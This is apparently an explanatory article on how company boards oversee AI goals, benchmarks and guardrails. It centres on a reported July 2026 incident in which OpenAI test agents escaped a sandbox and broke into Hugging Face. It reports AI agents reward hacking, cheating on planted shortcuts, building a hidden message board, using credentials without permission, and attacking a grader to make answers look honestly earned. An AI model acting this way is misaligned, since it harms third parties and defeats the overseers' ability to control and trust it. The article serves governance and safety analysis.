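# Board Oversight of AI Objectives, Benchmarks and Guardrails

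## What boards oversee, and what an AI system's goals, tests and limits are

A company that builds or uses artificial intelligence has to decide what each system should achieve, how to tell whether it has succeeded, and which methods are off limits. Board oversight of AI objectives, benchmarks and guardrails is the part of corporate governance that covers who makes these decisions and how much of that work the company's directors should see and approve.

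Directors began to give the subject serious attention in 2026. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* recounts that in April the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting with the heads of the largest American banks about a model that could hack corporations on its own. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. The same post cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm EY in which two-thirds of directors said their boards did not know enough about AI.

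### What a board does and what it leaves alone

A board of directors oversees a company's management, the executives and staff who run its daily work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out the board's main functions in its principles of corporate governance. The board chooses the chief executive and replaces them if necessary. It reviews and guides strategy, including large investments. It sets the company's risk appetite, meaning the types and degree of risk the company will accept to reach its goals. It also has to check that control systems exist and are sound, usually with the help of internal auditors who report to a committee of directors. In some countries supervisors and executives sit on separate boards and in others they share one, but the functions are much the same.

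Banking guidance separates the board's oversight from the work of management. Under *General credit risk management* (2026), issued by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, a bank's board approves the credit-risk strategy and reviews it at least once a year. The strategy covers which kinds of borrower, sector and region the bank will lend to, and at what expected profit. The board also approves the general criteria for granting credit. Executives turn the strategy and criteria into procedures, and staff at the appropriate level approve each loan and record who made the decision. For example, a board might cap lending to property developers at a tenth of the bank's total, but it would not choose the developers. The guidance asks board members not to override the lending process, because a director could use that power to help a friend get a loan. This approach dates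 back to at least 2000, when the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk* (2025) first appeared.

Although a bank's board stays out of individual loans, a review team independent of the lenders checks their work and reports to the directors, or to senior managers who have no authority to lend. The board or one of its committees also approves the risk controls before the bank enters a line of business that is new to it.

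An instruction to an AI system is harder to place on this scale than a loan. A product manager may write it, as with other operational details, but the system may then apply it to thousands of cases without anyone approving each one. That makes it closer to a lending criterion than to a loan. No board can read every instruction, and a board that tried would be managing. But the reasons for keeping directors away from individual loans do not apply to the rules that decide all the loans.

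Guidance differs somewhat on who sets a company's appetite for AI risk. Bujno, Davine and Abrash, in *Strategic Governance of AI*, a guide for directors from the consultancy Deloitte, suggest that the board ask whether management has properly defined that appetite. The OECD counts establishing it among the board's own functions. The two positions are compatible if management drafts and the board decides, but not if the board only confirms that a document exists. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, written for the US National Association of Corporate Directors, warn of "circular governance", in which the people under oversight dictate its terms. This is a real danger with AI because most directors find the technology hard to judge for themselves.

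### One agent and a pile of complaints

Suppose a phone company has 4,000 open complaints and puts an AI agent to work on them. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to complete a task. This one can read complaints, write to customers, issue refunds and change a case's status in the company's database. A manager tells it to reduce the number of open complaints. The agent could correct bills and book engineers. It could also reduce the number to zero by marking every case "closed" without reading any of them.

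The objective is what people say they want a system to achieve. Here it is "reduce open complaints", which already leaves out the manager's aim of solving customers' problems.

A reward is a number that training is designed to increase, as a stand-in for the objective. Developers use rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The phone company probably does no training, so its agent has no reward for this job, only an instruction and habits from earlier training. But the count of open cases plays a similar role, because the manager will judge the agent by it.

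A grader is a program, AI model or person that scores an attempt at a task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes an invented test for a support agent handling a refund. One check confirms that the ticket is marked as resolved in the database. Others confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, processed a refund of no more than 100 and sent a confirmation message. A second AI model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. An agent that closed tickets without reading them would fail most of these checks but pass the first, so a company that kept only that one, perhaps to save money, would give the agent full marks.

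Anthropic also separates what an agent reports from the outcome, which is the state of things when the attempt ends. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A grader can check the database to confirm a booking, but the database is weaker evidence that a complaint has been resolved, because the agent itself writes the status field. For complaints, the grader needs evidence that the agent cannot simply set, such as phone calls to a sample of the customers.

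A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure a system and compare it with others. Anthropic suggests that a team starting out collect 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, so a few dozen mishandled complaints would be enough for a first benchmark. A good score shows only how well the system did on those tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

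Closing the complaints unread is an example of reward hacking, earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, take the idea from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who described an agent finding an unintended way to maximise a stand-in for what its designer wanted. They also cite Skalse and colleagues (2022), who showed mathematically that, without restrictive assumptions, most pairings of a true objective with a stand-in are open to reward hacking in principle. A better metric than "open complaints" would help the phone company, but no metric is likely to remove the problem.

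Aldridge and Krawciw conclude that a financial firm should review an agent's reward function as rigorously as any other risk policy. They argue from where the risk arises, and do not show that firms which review their reward functions have fewer failures. Still, the conclusion follows naturally from the lending comparison, because a reward function shapes every later decision, as a credit criterion does.

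People can also cheat on an AI system's tests. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for cases where the agent exploits a weak grader using no more access than a normal test provides. Engineers can fix that weakness, but no repair to the grader will help if a developer deliberately leaks the answers to its own agent, because the problem is the developer's conduct. A board that hears only that "the score was unreliable" cannot tell whether the cause was a weak grader or leaked answers.

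A forbidden path is a way of reaching the objective that the company does not allow even if it works. Closing a complaint unread is one, and paying every complainant to drop the complaint may be another. A guardrail is any measure that stops, limits or flags behaviour the company has ruled out. The phone company's software might refuse to close a case that nobody has opened, or alert a supervisor when fifty cases close within a minute. Guardrails differ a good deal in strength. A company could truthfully tell its board that it has "a refund limit" of 100 whether the limit is only a check in a test or a block in the payment system. The check lowers the score of an agent that overpays during testing but does not prevent an overpayment to a real customer, while the block stops the money from leaving.

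A sandbox is a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems, so that an agent's mistakes inside it don't harm anything outside. The phone company could try its agent on a copy of the complaints database, with no outgoing email. The isolation may fail, so somebody has to test it.

### Developers and deployers

A developer is a company that trains AI models. It decides what to reward in training, which capabilities to test for before release (such as breaking into computer networks), and whether to release the model. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its own business, usually one built on another company's model. It decides what the system is for, which tools and data it may use, what instructions it receives, and which vendor supplies it. A developer is also a deployer when its own staff use its agents.

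Terms for organisations that build or use AI vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts any organisation that designs, builds or adapts an AI system as a developer, so a phone company that adapted a model it had bought would qualify. The Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, a British guide, points out that the European Union's AI Act places obligations on "providers" and "deployers", among others.

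Each company in the complaints example controls something that the other cannot see. The phone company has no say over what the model learned to do when a task gets difficult, and the developer doesn't know that this customer has given its agent permission to close cases. This is common because customer support, software creation and marketing run mostly on third-party AI products, according to Sandlin and colleagues. They point out that such products can give different results for identical inputs, and that a company following a standard purchasing process may accept a vendor's accuracy claims without securing a way to check them.

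A vendor can also change the product after the purchase. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a language model it did not build. The vendor upgrades the model, the fund's returns shift, and no alarm goes off because no single component is broken. A new version of the phone company's model could likewise interpret the same vague instruction differently from the old one.

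Many deployers seem poorly placed to notice. Sandlin and colleagues report a 2025 survey of US public company directors in which only 21 percent said their board had audited where the company was using AI. The Institute of Directors wants boards to ask for a live inventory of AI use, including AI embedded in suppliers' tools. Aldridge and Krawciw looked at 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in regulatory filings and found that 24 reported a formal governance policy. Some of the other 51 may have policies they did not mention, so the count is rough. A deployer also cannot assume that someone else is responsible for the gap. The same paper includes a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot.

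### Why a goal needs its limits beside it

The instruction "reduce open complaints" leaves the choice of means to whoever receives it. This usually works with a human employee, who knows without being told that closing 4,000 cases unread is grounds for dismissal. Managers routinely rely on such shared knowledge. Researchers can test whether managers can also rely on it with AI agents.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents difficult assignments framed to call for honest work, and planted a shortcut in most of them. In one, the agent had to locate a photograph from visual clues, while the image's metadata pointed to a file containing the coordinates. Trying to read the file counted as cheating, but merely noticing the pointer did not. Average cheating scores across ten task categories ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. An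 agent's scores could also vary widely between categories. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2 percent on board games and 100 percent on professional work for clients, where the shortcut was a competitor's finished document.

These tasks are designed to tempt agents, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a complaints agent would misbehave in an ordinary week. They are evidence against assuming that an agent will respect an obvious limit that nobody wrote down. Newer models are not safer in this respect by default, since Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less even when they found an opportunity.

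Cheating often fell substantially when the researchers wrote the limit down, either by adding "Don't cheat!" or by asking the agent to submit its own work. It did not stop, however, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored worse with the own-work reminder than without it. In one recorded run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. An instruction is therefore a weak guardrail on its own, and a company that wants to keep an agent from doing something also needs a measure that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

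Leaving out a limit can change the effect of a goal. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss fraud detection at banks, where a model can err by missing a fraud or by declining an honest customer. If the bank tunes the model to miss as little fraud as possible and nobody reviews a limit on wrongful declines, the model can learn to turn away disproportionate numbers of customers from a legally protected group. It can do this without data on race or sex, because other data can act as proxies. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see nothing wrong. A director who approved the goal of cutting fraud losses would have unknowingly approved a policy about whom the bank refuses to serve.

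Corporate governance already treats a company's goals and the means of reaching them as one subject. The OECD describes it as providing the structure through which a company sets its objectives and determines how to attain them. The Basel Committee wants a bank's risk tolerance and expected returns in a single strategy that the board approves. A bank that told its lenders only to grow the loan book would get growth, but it might discover a few years later that many of the loans were bad. For AI, the CLS Blue Sky Blog post proposes a "risk budget" that marks some uses as acceptable and others as no-go zones, with a named executive accountable for every high-impact system.

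Limits also prevent some useful work, and the same post observes that good banks do not reject all loans. An agent that needs a supervisor's signature to close any case will not clear many complaints. Unforeseen ways of reaching a goal are not always bad, either. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a test problem about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. An airline might disagree. Whether agents may use such loopholes is a decision about both the company's goals and its limits, and agents will make that decision themselves if nobody at the company does.

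## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a series of company decisions

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Some of the agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained other internal data. Nobody at OpenAI told them to do this, but its staff had chosen the test, the models, the safeguards and the time allowed, and they missed several chances to stop the test before the break-in.

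OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), released on August 26, is the fullest account of these choices, though it is the company's account of its own conduct. Fifteen state attorneys general had written that month to demand more details, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

### How OpenAI set up the test

OpenAI wanted to find the upper limit of its models' hacking ability. It runs such tests before releasing a model to decide which safeguards the released version needs. That reason fits GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, which OpenAI sells. It fits the other model less well, because that was a research prototype that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on the prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI tests its internal models in the same way, and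 there is a case for doing so because a capable agent can do harm before anyone sells it. Still, no launch of the prototype depended on testing it in July. OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, which is useful in a product but makes an agent harder to contain.

To find the upper limit, OpenAI switched off its production classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous hacking requests and block them in customers' products. With them on, a low score might have meant only that the classifiers had blocked the model. Switching them off made the test a reduced-safeguard run, a test or training run in which a company deliberately switches off one or more normal guardrails.

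The agents also worked without some protections that had little to do with measuring their skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post from the same day as the report, adds that the company's monitors, which read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI already used such monitors on most of its internal coding agents and on many training runs. A monitor that only reads and raises an alarm need not lower a score, so wanting to measure full capability does not explain leaving it out. Monitoring may have been off by default, with nobody changing the setting. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, quotes the journalist Harry Booth as reporting that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system, with no monitoring by default.

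OpenAI relied on isolation instead. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. The company says it had tested the sandbox and its controls balanced security against usefulness as it understood the threat at the time. The service had undiscovered flaws, and the agents got out through it. A director who was told in June that the agents had no direct internet access would have misjudged the risk, even though the statement was true.

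The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its creators suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 percent, which limited the score an honest agent could earn. The staff who launched the runs may not have known this number, because OpenAI presents it as a finding of its investigation, but it came from the company's own test results. Including unsolved tasks can be reasonable, since a benchmark that models can already complete cannot measure improvement. But OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible.

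OpenAI also let the agents work for a very long time, which it measures in reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces while it works through a problem. Some agents had token allowances far larger than any in OpenAI's customer products. The company found that agents with more tokens were more likely to probe the sandbox and to join an unauthorised exchange of messages with other agents. Of the tasks that the agents discussed there, 93 percent came from the unsolved set. Each unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. This doesn't prove that the tasks were impossible, or that impossibility alone led the agents to leave the sandbox, since an agent also spends longer on a problem that is possible but very hard.

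OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The company itself had chosen the tasks and trained the models to persist. The messages were harder to foresee in the spring but much easier by July. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026) that OpenAI assessed the risk at the start of the test and should have reassessed it as the agents gained new capabilities.

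### The chances to stop

The earliest known warning came in late May. Agents in training runs had by then been leaving one another notes for two weeks in the shared software service, which OpenAI had not intended as a way for them to communicate. By May 26, some had also reached the internet against the rules of their tasks. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists several other cases of odd behaviour that OpenAI dates to May 25, including one in which a model used someone's exposed access key without permission while answering a routine question about earnings.

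Training continued, and the prototype was partly trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs that produced it. A halt in May might therefore have changed the model itself as well as the conditions of the July test.

On June 27 a security tool flagged activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call response staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI has not explained why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially no employee reasoning, and that omission matters most here. The staff may have expected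 hacking in a hacking test. If so, the purpose of the test had made a real intrusion look normal. They may also have thought it minor if they did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, and OpenAI does not say that they knew.

The run continued for another week, until the agents' activity knocked the service out late on July 4. Responders investigated on July 5 and this time found the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, removed the agents' access credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

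According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know of the message board or understand its significance at the time, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. To the leaders, the events of July 5 therefore looked like a software fault that a software fix would solve. Had they understood the board's significance, they might have asked why the agents kept looking for ways out. By July 8 agents had reached the internet again and rebuilt their message board by different means. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the think tank cep, Küsters argues that patching a particular weakness is no longer enough, because what matters is whether a system finds another route back to the same behaviour.

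The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security tool raised a new alert on July 19, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On July 20, they linked the activity to the break-in, informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation entirely. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on July 21. It stopped all training and use of the prototype on July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more copy from the same family of models.

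Better monitoring could have given the company more time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the replay overstates how well they would detect something unfamiliar. An earlier alert would also have been of little use if the people who received it had let the run continue, as they did on June 27.

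### Who approved each decision

OpenAI has not publicly identified most of the approvers. The table shows what the company disclosed about each decision in its August report and post.

| Decision | What OpenAI has disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test for maximum hacking ability with classifiers off | OpenAI routinely tests internal and public models this way | Who approved it for this prototype |
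| Rely on the sandbox | OpenAI had tested the sandbox | Who judged it strong enough for this model |
| Use tasks no model had solved, with very large token allowances | OpenAI wanted to measure the models' limits | Who set the allowances, and whether anyone had counted the unsolved tasks |
| Continue after late May | "An internal team" saw the activity | Whom the team told |
| Continue after June 27 | On-call response staff advised against the need to stop | Who had the authority to accept or reject that advice |
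| Resume on July 7 | Responders had rebuilt the service and blocked the known weakness | Who approved the restart |

OpenAI describes two bodies that could have reviewed the tests. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses advanced models and their safeguards and makes recommendations to executives. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety and security practices. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on July 24 that the committee was overseeing the investigation. Directors therefore had a role after the break-in, but it is unclear whether they or the advisory group had considered the tests beforehand. OpenAI calls the testing "routine", which may mean that nobody sought special approval, but this is a guess.

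Two outside critics think the prototype should have had special treatment. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about the incident. The critics were judging the model by what it did to Hugging Face, which nobody knew when the test began. But the test was meant to find out how dangerous the model was, so whoever approved it could not safely assume a reassuring result and needed a sandbox strong enough for the worst plausible one.

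In its August plan, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart after agents misbehave. This suggests that not everyone knew in July who held those powers.

The company said in August that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but it does not appear to have published that review by early October. Its published material deals mainly with other matters. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that on September 16 it released a procedure under which employees can flag suspected misbehaviour and safety teams investigate. Simple cases become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI had promised disclosure rules after admitting that it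 had kept quiet about a separate episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts on one dormant German wiki.

A further review of the past activity of OpenAI's models was still going on in late September. By then the company had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Other companies may learn from this what happened to them, but it does not explain the advice of June 27 or the restart on July 7.

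### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has updated since July, that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It now also treats the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not pursue what their developers intended.

The agents' written reasoning supports this. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get the solution. Others saw the same messages, called the activity unethical and refused to join. Training had probably made matters worse, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* stresses. In one training task, an agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the program, and received a reward for a correct answer.

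The agents' motive may have been worse than simple cheating. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the activity of July 7 to 13 at OpenAI's request. They told Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, so that they could make those answers look honestly earned. OpenAI adds that its version of the grader did not check whether answers were earned honestly, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

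Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that OpenAI had switched off guardrails, that it may have built the test environment badly, and that AI systems have cheated on benchmarks for years. It still argues that anyone who plays the incident down as something other than a misaligned AI going rogue has missed the point. That seems right about the agents, but an alignment failure of this kind is partly a result of management's choices. OpenAI decided what to reward in training, and it later measured a steep fall in such behaviour when it gave the models the instructions and software that customers' versions use.

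Those who call the incident a security failure focus on the sandbox. David Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, says in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026) that assumptions about containment need to be much stronger than assumptions about a model's obedience. The outside investigators' figures support his view. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which some 700 joined the attack. If some agents refuse but hundreds do not, the refusals don't prevent harm, so the sandbox has to contain even the worst agents. OpenAI has since tightened isolation in its research systems. A purely technical diagnosis is weaker, however, because the agents escaped again after OpenAI had repaired the hole it knew about, and the company had evidence of their habits before it restarted the tests.

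That evidence is the main support for calling the incident a failure of incident response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the security practitioner Jake Williams, who says OpenAI's security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the shared service and still did not add enough monitoring to catch them next time. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". This is a professional opinion that no court has tested, and he treats the security team as if its members all knew the same things, when knowledge was scattered among several groups. OpenAI concedes part of the charge. It writes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the post of the same day that they "should have". The post also lists weak escalation among the causes.

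Others blame governance, meaning how the company assigns and oversees such decisions. Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who runs a network on AI governance, argued in July that boards still oversee AI as if it were fixed software that documents and occasional reviews can control. He was writing before most of the facts came out, and the Governance Intelligence article that carried his view wrongly placed the test environment on Hugging Face's platform. Later evidence strengthens his argument. TRT Haber's Turkish-language article *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to run models it knew to be dangerous, without adequate oversight, in a flawed test environment. These are allegations, but the case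 may reveal who approved the runs.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected early on to the idea that an AI "went rogue". "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," Cools said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), arguing that the phrase deflects some criticism from the company. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

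Cools is right that people removed the safeguards. The claim that the system "followed specific instructions" is less well supported. OpenAI has not released the exact prompt, as Forlini points out, but the company says the actions were unintended, and some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told the Inquirer that the agent had carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". This is compatible with Cools's main point, because people chose the conditions in which the agents could act on their own choice of target and steps.

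The failure of response is the best supported of the four diagnoses. By June 27 OpenAI's staff knew enough to stop the run, and stopping it would only have delayed a test. The governance diagnosis is plausible but harder to judge while the approvers remain unknown. If a senior executive restarted the tests knowing what staff had seen in May and June, that executive made a bad decision. If nobody at that level knew, the company had left a decision about other people's security to whoever was on call.

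## How a goal becomes a score: objectives, rewards and benchmarks

In the test that led to the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI turned the broad aim of learning how well its models could hack into a score on 898 tasks. Any company that builds or uses AI agents has to do something similar. Several people usually take part, and each can change the goal slightly without noticing.

### From a business aim to an instruction

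Executives at the phone company with 4,000 open complaints want fewer customers to leave because of bad service. The table traces that aim from the executives to the agent. Job titles vary by company, so the last column describes the usual pattern.

| Stage | What the goal looks like | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Business aim | Fewer customers leave because of bad service | Executives, within a strategy the board approves |
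| Written specification | Resolve each complaint within two days, politely and within the refund rules | A product manager, with legal and customer-service staff |
| Task set | 300 old complaints for the agent to practise on or take as a test | Engineers, or an outside supplier |
| Grader | A program that checks the case status, and a second AI model that reads the reply | Engineers, or an outside supplier |
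| Reward | Points that make some behaviour more likely in training | The developer's research staff |
| Instructions at use | "Reduce open complaints" | A manager at the deployer |

In this example the developer, not the phone company, set the rewards. The developer wrote its own specification, collected its own tasks and trained the model on those rewards before the phone company bought anything. The phone company then wrote a specification and a test for its complaints agent.

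The individual changes are often sensible. A product manager can't easily test whether customers will stay, because they may leave months later, so the manager specifies that complaints must be resolved within two days. Engineers build the test from complaints with complete records, which excludes the messiest cases. The grader checks the case status because phoning customers costs money. An agent could pass the whole test while the company kept losing customers at the same rate.

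Outside suppliers make some of these choices too. University researchers publish many benchmarks, and companies such as Scale AI sell developers tasks and graders for training. The supplier decides which problems are typical, how hard they should be and what counts as a pass, and its customers inherit those decisions and any mistakes. A supplier that sold training tasks and also ran a well-known benchmark could raise its customers' scores just by making the two similar, so a buyer should ask whether it does both.

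### What OpenAI and Anthropic put in writing

Two developers publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI first released its document, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes it. Any employee can comment or propose a change, and dozens have contributed text. "A broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version, which seems to mean people from research, product, safety, legal and other departments. OpenAI does not name one person who is accountable for the result.

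The Model Spec contains a few rules that customers cannot override and more defaults that they can. It also ranks instructions. As Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the limits, businesses that build applications direct the model within those limits, and users direct it within whatever room remains. If the agent runs on an OpenAI model, the phone company's manager is giving orders under rules that OpenAI wrote.

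OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that aim on their own, because a model would then decide for itself which instructions were good for society. OpenAI also states in its Model Spec that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time users spend in the product that does not benefit them. Readers cannot confirm this from the Model Spec, because the evidence would be in the rewards and graders, which the document does not contain.

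That omission is deliberate. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people. It usually aims up to three months ahead of what current models do. One of several reasons OpenAI gives for models falling short of it is that training can accidentally teach behaviour the document forbids. If a company's specification bans cheating but its graders award points for it, the model will learn from the graders.

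On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The revision also gave models clearer directions on side effects and on when they have authority to act, according to Infobae. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI conceded its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a hard case. Hard cases matter most for an agent at work, which may receive an instruction it can satisfy only by slightly exceeding its authority.

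Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is more of an essay on character. The company wrote it mainly for the model, and generally prefers explaining its reasons and cultivating judgement to issuing strict rules. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts, and several Claude models supplied comments and some first drafts. Azar (2026) reported in January, in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to generate training text and to rank the model's answers. It therefore affects the reward more directly than a statement meant only for the public would. But someone still has to decide how a principle such as honesty affects the ranking of two particular answers.

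Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and wants all its other guidance to be consistent with it. It is less clear who has authority over the constitution. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* objects that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. The acknowledgements list dozens of people who gave feedback, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but this does not show that they approved the text. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A director who has read it should still ask what governs those models.

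### Why a high score contains error

Suppose V is the true value of an agent's work, meaning how far it serves the aim, and S is the score. The difference between them is the error, E:

S = V + E

The error in a score includes luck, mistakes in the grader and anything the agent gained by cheating. It can be negative, as when a faulty test rejects good work. If a company measures one agent once and the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, the score is a fair estimate. But if the company compares many agents and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is usually too high, because the winner usually got there partly by being good and partly through a positive error.

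A simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 100 versions of an agent are scored, and each score is the agent's true value plus an independent error. The true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors follow one with a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5, because the variances add (9 + 16 = 25). The best of the 100 scores will on average be about 12.5 points above the mean. The expected share of true value in that lead is 9/25, the true variance divided by the total variance. So on average the winner is about 4.5 points better than the mean, and the other 8 points are error.

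If the company tries 1,000 versions, the best score rises to about 16.2 points above the mean, of which 5.8 are real and 10.4 are error. Trying ten times as many versions has raised the best score by 3.7 points, of which only 1.3 are real improvement. Selecting by score still helps in this example, but the company should expect less from the winner than its score suggests and should measure it again with a test that played no part in choosing it.

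Real errors can be worse than this. An agent that finds a way to cheat may gain 50 points at once, which would be practically impossible if errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The agent may also cheat instead of doing the work, so that the true value falls as the error rises. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

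This could happen with the complaints agent. Suppose a vendor offers the phone company two versions of the agent and charges $2 for every complaint either one closes. Each version works through 1,000 similar complaints.

| | Careful version | Hasty version |
|---|---|---|
| Solved (true value) | 700 | 550 |
| Closed but not solved (error) | 20 | 400 |
| Closed (score) | 720 | 950 |
| Vendor's fee | $1,440 | $1,900 |
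| Fee per complaint solved | $2.06 | $3.45 |

The hasty version scores higher because it closes 230 more complaints, but it solves 150 fewer. If half of its 400 disappointed customers complain again, it will close 190 of those 200 new cases at the same rate, and the vendor will earn another $380 from problems it failed to solve the first time. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the vendor may keep whichever version brings in more money.

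The phone company could expose the difference by calling 50 customers chosen at random from each version's closed cases. It could expect about 49 to say their problem was solved for the careful version and 29 for the hasty one. Chance might move the second figure by several customers either way but would be very unlikely to close the gap. The company could then pay for the number of solved complaints estimated from the sample. Some error would remain, since a customer may say that a problem is solved and find out later that it isn't.

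### When training rewards the shortcut

Reinforcement learning repeatedly applies this kind of selection to a model's attempts at a task. If an attempt scores well because of an error in the grader, the model learns to exploit the error.

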